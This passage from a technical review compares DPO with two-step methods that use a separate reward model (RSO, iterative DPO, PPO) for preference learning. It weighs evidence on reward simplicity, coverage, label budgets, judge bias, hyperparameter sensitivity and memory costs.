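Including π_ref accounts for more of the difference between DPO and the explicit reward than scoring token by token does. The measure depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their order, so a model that ranked every pair correctly by a margin of 0.1 would score only 0.525. The explicit reward model was also trained with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two.

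A better test used each reward to choose among up to 25 responses, a choice that depends only on how the reward ranks them. The explicit reward again did best and DPO's implicit reward worst once the number of responses was large enough. So the explicit reward seems to rank new responses better, but this experiment can't show why.

### Is the reward really simpler?

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, that learning to judge a response is easier than learning to write one. This matches the earlier argument that rewards may be simpler than policies. They also prove a result for any set of simple rewards, provided the policy class contains the Gibbs policy for each reward. Fitting the best reward in the set and optimising against it then gives the same result as fitting the policy directly with the search limited to those Gibbs policies. A direct method could therefore match the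 two-step method if it could impose this limit, but they know of no practical way to do so without learning the reward first.

The argument that a large reward network would find a simple reward relies on the common observation that neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. Shi and colleagues needed a sparsity penalty to prove their separation, so the empirical claim goes beyond the theorem.

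As evidence that reward models can be simple, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* varied their size. Models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters performed almost equally well when choosing among up to 25 responses, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. This suggests that a small network is enough to judge summaries. However, choosing the best of n responses changes a policy only a little. Xiong and colleagues quote an upper bound on the resulting KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.3 for n = 25, while PPO runs can reach a KL divergence above 25. The test therefore can't show whether a small reward model remains accurate under stronger optimisation, where the over-optimisation curves depend on the reward model's size.

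The explanation also implies that the two-step method should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The paper reports two tests of this on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with the two-step run starting from the DPO model.

| Task | Measure | DPO | Two-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-word summaries | Win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Matching a hidden reference summary | ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

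Writing a two-word summary is almost a single choice, so the policy should be about as simple as the reward. As predicted, the advantage of using a separate reward model nearly vanished on this task. The advantage was absent, also as predicted, when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model can't see. A reward model would have to know the reference to score summaries this way, and a model that knew the reference could simply copy it.

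Coverage could also explain both results. If a policy gives each token 1.1 times its reference probability, the ratio for a whole response is about 156 at the normal limit of 53 tokens, but only 1.6 at the 5-token limit used for two-word summaries. Short responses are therefore much easier to cover. In the ROUGE-L test, the fine-tuned model produced the offline pairs, and DPO had nearly caught up in an earlier test under that condition. A reward model that can't predict the hidden text also provides little useful signal for training a policy. The tests are consistent with the simplicity explanation, but they don't separate it from these alternatives.

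A longer task would be a stronger test of the theory. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts a larger advantage for multi-turn conversations and for agents that plan many steps ahead, but does not measure it.

### The same budget of labels

Xiong and colleagues compared methods using a known "gold" reward, which came from a 13-billion-parameter reward model and stood in for human judgement. Their policy had 3 billion parameters. All methods used β = 0.1 and 77,000 labelled comparisons, on prompts from a dataset of helpful conversations.

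Three offline methods, DPO, RSO and multi-step RSO, received every comparison at the start. RSO fits a reward, uses rejection sampling to draw responses that approximate that reward's Gibbs policy, and then runs DPO on those responses with labels from the learned reward. Multi-step RSO reaches the same target through the sequence of decreasing β values described earlier. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 comparisons and used the other 52,000 labels on new responses over three rounds.

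| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on a different prompt set | Win rate against DPO, gold reward | Score against DPO, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.27 | −0.21 | – | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% | 50% |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% | 53% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% | 57% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% | 65% |

Comparing DPO with multi-step RSO tests whether a separate reward estimate gets more from the same labels. Multi-step RSO achieved a gold reward 0.44 higher than DPO's, and its responses were no longer on average (240 against 241 in the paper's length measure). DPO also had an advantage, because Xiong and colleagues used the gold reward to select its best checkpoint. They suspect that rewards generalise better than policies because they are less complex, but multi-step RSO also trains on responses closer to its target policy, so coverage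 could again explain the gain.

According to the online theorems, labels on new responses should help, and iterative DPO, which uses such labels, did score highest. Without any new labels, multi-step RSO achieves about 85% of iterative DPO's improvement over DPO when judged by gold reward, but less than half when judged by GPT-4. The GPT-4 evaluation used only 100 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, so RSO's score of 53% is indistinguishable from a tie.

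Xiong and colleagues also found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss usually did not have the highest gold reward. The best checkpoint could appear after two or three passes through the data. The theorems give only an upper bound on how far a policy with a small error on the comparisons can fall short of the best one, so a checkpoint with lower error can still have lower reward.

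A newer comparison gives weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested DDO-RM, which uses a learned reward to compute a target distribution over candidate responses and trains the policy to match it. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, DDO-RM ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. A second measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve, improved only from 0.532 to 0.538. They call the results preliminary and note that PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer baseline, because DPO uses no reward model.

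### Judges and tuning

Win rates from different studies are hard to combine. On TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO's win rate was 44.4% in Song and colleagues' experiment, 47.3% in *Beyond RLHF* and 54.9% in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The two-step method led DPO by about 25 percentage points in *Beyond RLHF* but by only 6 in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Those two studies used different GPT-4 judges and different algorithms for the policy step, so the size of the lead can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

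The judge can also favour longer answers. When Xiong and colleagues applied iterative DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.5% after three rounds, but 24.2% when corrected for length. They suspect that the reward model supplying the labels favoured long responses. A judge can also lack independence from the training signal. In the Swamy study's tests with narrower data and two-word summaries, GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results.

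Both methods are sensitive to tuning. Xiong and colleagues describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to its settings and even to details of the code, so an untuned PPO run is a poor test of the two-step method. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO performed significantly better with a low learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Shi and colleagues used a rate more than 300 times as high in the data-efficiency test described earlier, though on a different model. This strengthens the suspicion that DPO's settings caused part of its disadvantage in that test.

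### Memory and computation

The direct method's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources. Xiong and colleagues explain that PPO often needs a reward model, a value network and a reference model in addition to the policy, and each can be as large as the policy. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

This rough estimate assumes that each network has 7 billion weights, and that a network takes 16 bytes per weight in training, including gradients and optimiser state, and 2 bytes per weight when frozen. PPO trains the policy and value networks and keeps the reward and reference models frozen, which takes 252 GB. DPO takes 126 GB, or 112 GB if developers compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. These figures exclude the memory needed to process text.

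The two-step method also has to train the reward model and generate responses, while DPO generates none. In the Swamy study, 25 responses to each of 92,900 prompts came to 2.3 million, or up to 123 million tokens. They were all sampled in one batch to save computation, whereas PPO would generate new responses throughout training. A smaller reward model reduces the computation, and the best-of-25 results suggest that this can work, at least when the policy stays near π_ref.

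*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* claims that an explicit reward model trains faster than an implicit one by a factor proportional to the length of the response. That speedup seems too large. A transformer computes the probabilities of all tokens in a given response in a single pass, so most of the computation is the same for both.

### What developers run

Liu and colleagues still describe the two-step pipeline as the standard framework, and PPO as one of its most widely used algorithms. Developers use simple heuristics to approximate the exploration that the online theorems require. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic compared responses from models at different stages of training, while Meta varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Both methods make the two responses in a pair differ, but neither estimates which comparison would be most informative.

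Reinforcement learning is now also used for more than fitting human comparisons. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Thomson Reuters adapted open-weight Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. Their pipeline included reinforcement learning on complete research tasks, with rewards designed to encourage faithful use of sources and accurate citations. The final training run for the larger model cost an estimated $450,000 at most in GPU time, though the whole project cost about $40 million.

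The bounds on reward estimation do not cover a reward that developers design rather than learn from comparisons. Such a reward has no sampling error from a finite set of labels, but it can still be misspecified, and a policy can exploit its mistakes.
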